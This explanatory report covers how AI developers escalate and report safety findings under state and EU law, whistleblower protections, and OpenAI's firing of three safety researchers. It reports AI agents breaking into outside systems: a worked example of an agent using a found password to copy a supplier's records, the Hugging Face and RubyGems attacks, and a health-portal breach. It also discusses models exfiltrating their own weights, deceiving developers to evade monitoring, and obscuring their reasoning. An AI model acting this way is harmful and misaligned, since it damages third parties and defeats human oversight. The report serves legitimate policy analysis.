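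If the response is inadequate, the evaluators go to the second tier, an independent oversight body. The paper's examples are the company's board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The SSC could halt a release over a finding, whereas the Trust would have to replace directors, a slow way to fix a monitoring gap. The paper does not specify how serious a finding must be before the evaluators take it to this tier.

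Evaluators could be especially useful to the SSC, whose part-time members appear to have few staff of their own. If the evaluators reported directly to the committee every quarter, it would no longer depend on management for information. It could then set deadlines for repairs and ask the evaluators to check the work.

The third tier is a government body. In particularly serious cases, such as a possible violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluators would send it a special report with few redactions. The contract would specify which findings qualified, which agency would receive them and what would stay confidential. Unlike an evaluator, an agency might have the power to investigate or order repairs.

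But Charnock and colleagues warn that this last tier "may be difficult to establish while embedded assessments remain voluntary." A company that invites evaluators in takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. If the evaluators can also report it to the government, it may restrict their access or not invite them at all. Charnock and colleagues therefore leave the government tier out of their recommended starting point and make it a priority for strengthening the assessments later. In the meantime, they want contracts to preserve individual evaluators' right to blow the whistle.

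The older monitors avoided this difficulty because the companies had little choice but to accept an outsider who reported to the government. Facebook was settling a case, Millstone's operator wanted to restart its reactors, and PG&E had been convicted of crimes. California's lawsuit could put OpenAI in a similar position, because a settlement or court order could require a monitor who reports to the attorney general.

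A law could do the same for every large developer without waiting for a violation. Illinois took a step in this direction with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Accepting an auditor doesn't put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors must accept one too. However, an annual audit provides much less oversight than a permanent monitor, and auditors would need a duty to report unresolved issues to the state before they could serve as the third tier.

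## What AI developers must disclose to governments, and how fast

AI developers must report some events to governments even if their safety committees would rather keep them internal. In the United States, these duties come from state laws. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). In December 2026, California's law was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own reporting duty.

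### The rules in four jurisdictions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as a large developer and has extra duties. Every covered developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

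- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

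A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its framework, makes a misleading statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For any company that can face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so 300 unmonitored agents could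 count as one violation or 300.

New York's RAISE Act sets a faster deadline of 72 hours. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopted some of California's key definitions and authorized a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

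Illinois's SB 315 also closely follows California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Illinois also requires an annual outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits and other duties may not begin right away, since MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, predicted that most operational requirements would start by 2028.

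The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

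| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Exempt from public records requests; only staff who need the information may see it | $1 million per violation |
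| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Restricted access to reports on internal use | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent | Certain incident reports exempt from public disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million |
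| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | AI Office | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, longer for some other harms | Officials must protect confidential information, but may share it with foreign regulators | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One incident on every clock

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI company's engineers are using a coding agent built on an unreleased model. On day 1 the agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to a software supplier's server and copies customer records. The on-call engineer receives an alert but sees only a connection to an unfamiliar address. On day 2 a security analyst traces the address to the supplier and writes that the agent probably got in. On day 3 the committee reads the logs and confirms it. Nobody is hurt, and the supplier loses about $2 million.

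If every law applied, and each clock started with the committee's finding, the company would have these deadlines:

- **Day 6:** New York and Illinois.
- **Day 8:** the EU's AI Office.
- **Day 18:** California.

The analyst's note could bring some of these deadlines forward. Under the New York act, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the wording reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York report might then be due on day 5. The Code of Practice counts from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code can cover harm that a model is only "reasonably suspected" of causing. The EU report could therefore be due on day 7.

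But the company may not owe any of these reports. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so those parts of California's definition don't apply. If the agent had deleted its log entries to hide the login, the deception category might apply, but the company would still have to decide whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which appears with the institute's recommendations for amending SB 53, argues that a developer can't make that judgment with confidence. SB 53 also wouldn't require a report if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

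The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois, because their definitions are very similar to California's. Their deadlines are shorter, but that makes little difference for an incident that doesn't meet those definitions.

A company can also argue about when the clock starts. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". The company's lawyers might say that nobody has discovered a critical safety incident until someone decides that the event meets the legal definition. If their review lasted until day 24, they would put California's deadline at day 39. New York's wording leaves less room for this argument, since knowing the facts can be enough. But the facts have to suggest a *critical safety incident*. The lawyers could accept on day 2 that the agent had broken in and still dispute whether the break-in was critical.

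A committee makes this kind of delay harder because its written finding is dated. The company could hardly claim that it discovered the break-in on day 24 if the minutes from day 3 describe it. Management might therefore want to postpone the committee's meeting, so the committee's staff should record when they received each piece of evidence.

### Why the EU duty may capture few incidents

The EU deadline in the example depends on the break-in counting as a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that it clearly does under the AI Act. The act originally covered AI *systems*, meaning products with a particular use, and legislators added rules for the underlying *models* after ChatGPT appeared. They didn't adapt the definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental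 rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only category that could plausibly cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the attack, even though it was the best-known AI incident of the year.

The European Commission has tried to fix this by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition in its guidelines. One example the guidelines give is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so a model can apparently cause a breach as well as be the target of one. The Code of Practice also covers these breaches. But neither document binds the courts or clearly explains how serious a breach must be. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also lists the criteria for reporting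 serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

The act's coverage of internal models is also uncertain, because its rules apply mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. In the invented case, only an unreleased model broke in, so the company would have a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

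OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases show that a company can treat similar attacks differently, but two or three cases from one company are too few to show how often developers will report.

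The institute wants officials and courts to interpret the duty according to its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed about dangerous models. This reading is reasonable, and the Commission seems to favor it. But until a court agrees, a committee that tells management it must report a break-in to the EU will be relying on a contested interpretation.

### When management refuses a fix

A bigger gap for safety committees is that these laws mostly require companies to report incidents and publish frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before SB 53, recommended incident reporting as a way to learn about harm after a model's release, but a committee's unresolved issue may involve neither harm nor a release.

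In the earlier example, 300 agents ran without the monitoring the company had promised. Suppose the board responds to the committee's finding by letting the research team put them back online with the faulty monitor, and nothing goes wrong that week.

In California, a company that breaks a promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53 may be breaking the law. This helps the committee, which can warn management about the penalty, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report the violation to the attorney general. The rule also doesn't cover promises missing from the published framework, and OpenAI left several older ones out of its version.

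The ban on misleading statements helps the committee somewhat, though indirectly. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the steps it took to follow its framework for that model. If the company wrote that it had monitored every agent, the committee's finding would make it hard to pass off that statement as an honest mistake. But the company could wait until the next release to publish anything, and then describe its monitoring vaguely.

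The quarterly summaries come closer to covering the refusal. A large developer must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A finding that 300 agents lacked a working monitor probably doesn't count, because it establishes that the company broke a rule without estimating what could happen as a result. If the committee's staff also assessed whether the agents could escape control and cause a catastrophe, the company would have to include that assessment in a summary.

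A committee could therefore ask for a risk assessment whenever it makes a serious finding about internal use. This would tell the state something about the danger, although the company would write the summary and could leave out the board's refusal. The Institute for Law & AI identifies the opposite tactic, in which a developer limits what the state learns by assessing internal risks less thoroughly. The company decides what gets assessed unless the committee can order an assessment itself.

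New York also requires these confidential summaries, so the same approach might work there. Its new office could perhaps write rules requiring more detail about internal safety findings, but only within the powers the act gives it.

Illinois has the best chance of discovering the refusal, through its annual audit. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions requirements on the auditor's access and on the publication of results. An auditor who asked for the committee's unresolved findings would see that the board had let the agents back online. But if the board did this in March and the audit took place the following February, the agents could already have run for eleven months.

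In the EU, the refusal alone would not be a serious incident. Companies that sign the code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, but the research team's agents might never reach the market.

A company could close the gap without a new law. SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. In that description, the company could promise that its committee will notify the attorney general within 15 days if management misses a deadline for a serious violation. Breaking that promise would carry the same penalty as breaking any other part of the framework. But the company could later remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

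California is considering much broader changes. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend ways to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published in November, recommends replacing the 15-day deadline with 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the invented break-in, that would move California's deadline from day 18 to day 5. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators could not introduce bills to enact these proposals until 7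 December.

The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to be required to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. This would settle most of the argument over the break-in. The institute also wants companies to be required to look for incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting by staying ignorant, and wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. Officials investigating an incident could then demand the committee's minutes and discover that the board had overruled it. But neither the institute's list nor the governor's summary includes a duty to report the refusal before an incident happens.

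### Privilege and self-incrimination

A company's lawyers may object that information is privileged, even when a law requires a report or a committee decides to send one voluntarily. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. Describing a break-in to a lawyer therefore doesn't make the break-in privileged, though the company can withhold the lawyer's memo about it.

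An SB 53 incident report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use, little of which could be privileged. A voluntary report is easier to send if the committee keeps its lawyer's advice in a separate document from the evidence, the deadline and management's reply. If they are all in one file, management may be able to stop the committee from releasing it, because the company holds the privilege. If the company gives a privileged document to one agency, most federal appeals courts will find that it has waived the privilege against everyone else, including people who sue it later.

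Self-incrimination is a weaker objection for the company, since American corporations have no Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. Individual employees do have that right, so an engineer who turned off the agent's restrictions might reasonably want her own lawyer before she explains why.

Companies have a realistic fear that reporting a break-in by one of their AI agents could lead to prosecution. The Institute for Law & AI thinks there is a plausible argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to companies whose agents break into other people's systems. Courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility, but the institute wants prosecutors to test the argument.

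In the EU, reporting a serious incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the rules on personal data breaches, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. A regulator can still use the facts in a report to start an investigation.

A *safe harbor* would go further by shielding companies from sanctions if they report, as the American aviation program does for pilots. The institute also suggests a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring them. Either might have encouraged OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. But a sensible safe harbor would not protect a board that had knowingly refused a fix.

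### Trade secrets, security and public records

Companies also worry that a report will reveal how their models work or how to attack them. SB 53 lets a developer redact its *published* documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must say, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York has a similar rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A committee should check these redactions, because a company could remove an embarrassing test result and call it a security risk.

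California relies on confidentiality instead of redaction to protect incident reports filed with the state. Officials may share the reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Access to reports on internal use is even more restricted.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that this secrecy prevents California from sharing incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. If the agent in the example got in through a flaw in widely used software, the state couldn't pass on the report to warn another company whose agents might find the same flaw. The institute recommends confidential alerts, which could describe the flaw without naming the company that reported it.

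The public will see only totals and anonymous descriptions of incidents. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow, the report may contain very little, even though AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems during the year it covers.

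Public records law could discourage a committee from writing to the state voluntarily. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from public records requests: critical safety incident reports, assessments of internal-use risks, and reports from employees covered by its whistleblower rules. If a committee wrote that the board had refused to fix a monitor, its letter might not fit any of these. Other exemptions, such as those for law enforcement investigations, could still protect the letter, but the committee couldn't be sure before sending it. A state could encourage such letters by exempting them too.

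## Protecting committee members and staff from retaliation

If a committee tells the state that the board has refused a fix, the company may be able to fire whoever signed the letter. *Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or any other harm that an employer imposes on someone for raising or escalating a concern. Most American employers can dismiss an employee for any reason, or for none, unless a law forbids it. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but they usually protect an employee only if she belongs to a covered group, reports a covered problem, and takes it to a recipient listed in the law.

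### What a dismissed employee has to prove

On 1 March, the analyst found that 300 agents were running without a monitor. Suppose the company fires her on 20 March for emailing a log file to her personal account. She did send the file, which company policy forbids, but she believes her managers would have overlooked it if she hadn't reported the agents.

Under the usual rule in American retaliation cases, the company only has to give a lawful reason for firing an employee who made a report. She must then prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made it. That is hard because the company holds most of the evidence. If it says it fired her for emailing files home, for example, it knows how many other people did the same and what happened to them. Managers also rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report.

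Stronger laws divide the burden of proof. The analyst only has to show that her report was a *contributing factor*, meaning one reason for the dismissal, even a minor one. The timing would help her, as would a message from her manager complaining about the finding. The company must then prove by *clear and convincing evidence*, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have fired her anyway. It would probably lose if it had only warned ten colleagues who also emailed files home, and probably win if it had fired all ten. The rule gives the company a reason to disclose its disciplinary records, without excusing real misconduct.

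In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray said the bank had fired him in 2012 for resisting pressure to slant his research, while UBS blamed job cuts. A jury had sided with Murray, but in February 2025, 13 years after he lost his job, an appeals court threw out the verdict over the wording of the jury instructions and ordered a new trial.

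*Interim reinstatement* is meant to reduce the harm from such delays by returning the employee to work while the case continues. The Labor Department can order it under Sarbanes-Oxley after an initial investigation, though courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce those orders. For a safety committee, reinstatement would also bring back the person familiar with the file. An employee who wins her case can typically get her job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal fees. At an AI company, unvested shares may be worth far more than the salary, so the size of the award may depend largely on whether the court includes them.

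Filing deadlines also differ widely. An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley, but only 30 under the main federal workplace safety law. An employee who spends six weeks negotiating severance could lose her claim under the workplace safety law before she speaks to a lawyer.

### Who can use California's SB 53

SB 53's own whistleblower rules protect *covered employees*, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify. An engineer who discovers by chance that her coding assistant is an untested model probably doesn't, and neither does an outside director on a safety committee, who isn't an employee.

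A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but not proof. She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. That last group probably includes a safety committee's staff. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

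SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and requires clear and convincing evidence from the company. A court can grant temporary relief before trial. Developers can't use contracts or policies to prevent the disclosures the law protects. SB 53 sets no deadline of its own for retaliation lawsuits, but California generally allows three years for claims based on a statute.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever reports a problem a monthly update on the investigation. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. Management therefore can't lawfully keep a complaint from the board permanently, although the directors might not see it for three months.

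Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the legislature's late amendments to these rules narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object to the high threshold for danger. An employee who foresaw a $2 million break-in at a software supplier would not come close to meeting it.

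State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that people inside AI companies needed protection when they disclosed serious risks. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported violations of law, so SB 53 added protection for reporting some dangers that break no law. The general law still applies to employees outside the narrow group that SB 53 protects. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published safety framework, an ordinary engineer who reports a breach to the state can rely on the general law.

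This addresses much of the criticism in cases that involve a violation. The narrow definition does the most harm when an engineer thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule. It also leaves out contractors, who may do much of a company's testing.

### The European and nuclear rules

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors. A non-executive director who sat on a safety committee and reported a breach would therefore have legal protection.

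Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a committee member or employee could report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The directive also protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower who reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal a breach.

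The directive's burden of proof favors the reporter even more than California's does. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer must then prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. In the earlier example, the analyst wouldn't need the manager's angry message.

But the directive covers only breaches of certain EU laws, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks none of them. Each member country also sets its own penalties and procedures. An engineer in San Francisco who lost her job for reporting an AI Act breach to EU regulators would probably still have to rely on American law.

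In the American nuclear industry, the regulator can punish retaliation directly. Under 10 CFR 50.7, a plant's operator and its contractors may not discriminate against an employee for reporting a possible violation to them or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or for refusing to take part in one. The NRC can impose a fine or suspend the plant's license. The rule also bans settlement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety issues. It doesn't prevent all retaliation, since it was in force when managers at the Millstone plant punished dissent.

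The employee's own remedy comes from section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which applies the contributing-factor test and can order her reinstatement. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within a year, she can go to federal court. Interim reinstatement is available only after a hearing is decided in her favor.

Courts and Congress also had to settle whether nuclear workers whose job is to find violations count as whistleblowers. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a federal appeals court protected a quality control inspector who had reported problems to his employer. Another appeals court decided the same year that such internal reports were not protected. Congress resolved the conflict in 1992 by protecting internal reports.

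A company could make the same argument about a safety committee's staff, saying that writing up a violation is just their work. Some federal civil servants still face a higher standard of proof because reporting violations is part of their job, according to a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley that Capitol Releases reposted. Grassley has proposed applying the contributing-factor test to them too. California's general law already protects a report even if making it is part of the employee's job.

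### The proposed federal act

No federal whistleblower law specifically protects AI workers. Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI-related law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

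Legisletter's *S. 1792* says the bill would let workers take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who won a retaliation case could get her job back with double back pay. The bill would also bar contracts that commit workers in advance to settling such disputes in private arbitration.

The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act mainly argue that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the federal government (Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Twenty-two groups wrote to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because it covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no law has been broken. Federal employees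 have had that standard for decades, and the courts haven't required them to foresee a catastrophe.

The bill was still pending in November 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them.

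*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship.

Federal action could also weaken state protections. The House's FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A reworked version would override only weaker state laws. Whether either version would displace SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on the final wording.

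| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | What the employer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A violation of SB 53, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason |
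| EU directive, for the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases | Properly justified grounds, once the reporter shows a report and harm |
| Section 211 and 10 CFR 50.7 | Employees of nuclear operators and their contractors | A possible violation of nuclear safety law | The employer, the NRC or Congress | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
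| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security vulnerability, a violation, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | The employer, the Justice Department or Congress | To be decided under procedures for federal whistleblower claims |

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

A company can also keep employees quiet by threatening to take away compensation they have already earned. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In a post that August, Sam Altman said the company had removed its non-disparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel vested equity, according to an article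 reposted by CapEdge.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. The Verge lists the commitments they wanted from AI companies: no non-disparagement agreements, a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture open to criticism, and no retaliation. Anonymous reports would go to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

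SB 53 adopted parts of this, including the anonymous channel, but reports made through that channel go only to people inside the company. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes public.

That summer anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI. Five senators then asked Altman whether employee agreements had stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. An SEC rule forbids using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges under that rule. Among other things, it had withheld deferred pay from some departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints. But the rule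 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so an engineer with an ordinary safety concern can't count on it.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the same incident.

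The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, of passing on the information. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

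OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In a post on X reported by the Associated Press (2026), the company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it needed a high degree of trust. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said they had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but hasn't published the details.

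The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say the company never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Nearly a year earlier, she had asked the company to remove her access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

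Outsiders can't settle this without the company's file. A company has legitimate reasons to control information about its model designs, and permission to speak to an evaluator doesn't cover every subject or every app. But OpenAI's public explanation is too general to check against the researchers' detailed account. Balesni himself said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation and a lack of sleep.

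Koch (2026) is harsher, arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for allegedly doing so. The dismissals came two days after the company signed a White House accord that called for independent outside auditors. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he has a position in this debate. He also assumes that the information shared was of the kind OpenAI had agreed to give evaluators, which is the point in dispute.

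### The response from OpenAI and Congress

In October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and keep its researchers talking openly with outside safety experts. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

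An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and didn't fire people for raising concerns. There is no public record of a response by the SSC, and it isn't clear whether it has the power to review a safety researcher's dismissal. It could at least ask for the investigation file and interview the staff the researchers described as frightened.

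On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but nothing public shows whether they got them. They couldn't compel a reply while their party was in the minority. From January, a Democratic committee chair could seek a subpoena.

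By early December, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on the dismissals. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on more general laws, not on SB 53's whistleblower rules.

If the researchers sued under SB 53, their safety work would probably give them a good argument that they were covered employees. It would be harder to show that they had made protected disclosures. METR and Greenblatt aren't on the law's list of recipients. Korbak complained inside OpenAI that METR was getting too little access. That audience is permitted, but he would have to connect the complaint to a violation or a catastrophic danger. Balesni discussed his proposal on visible reasoning with a director and a senior executive, who are also a permitted audience, but he would have to show the same connection.

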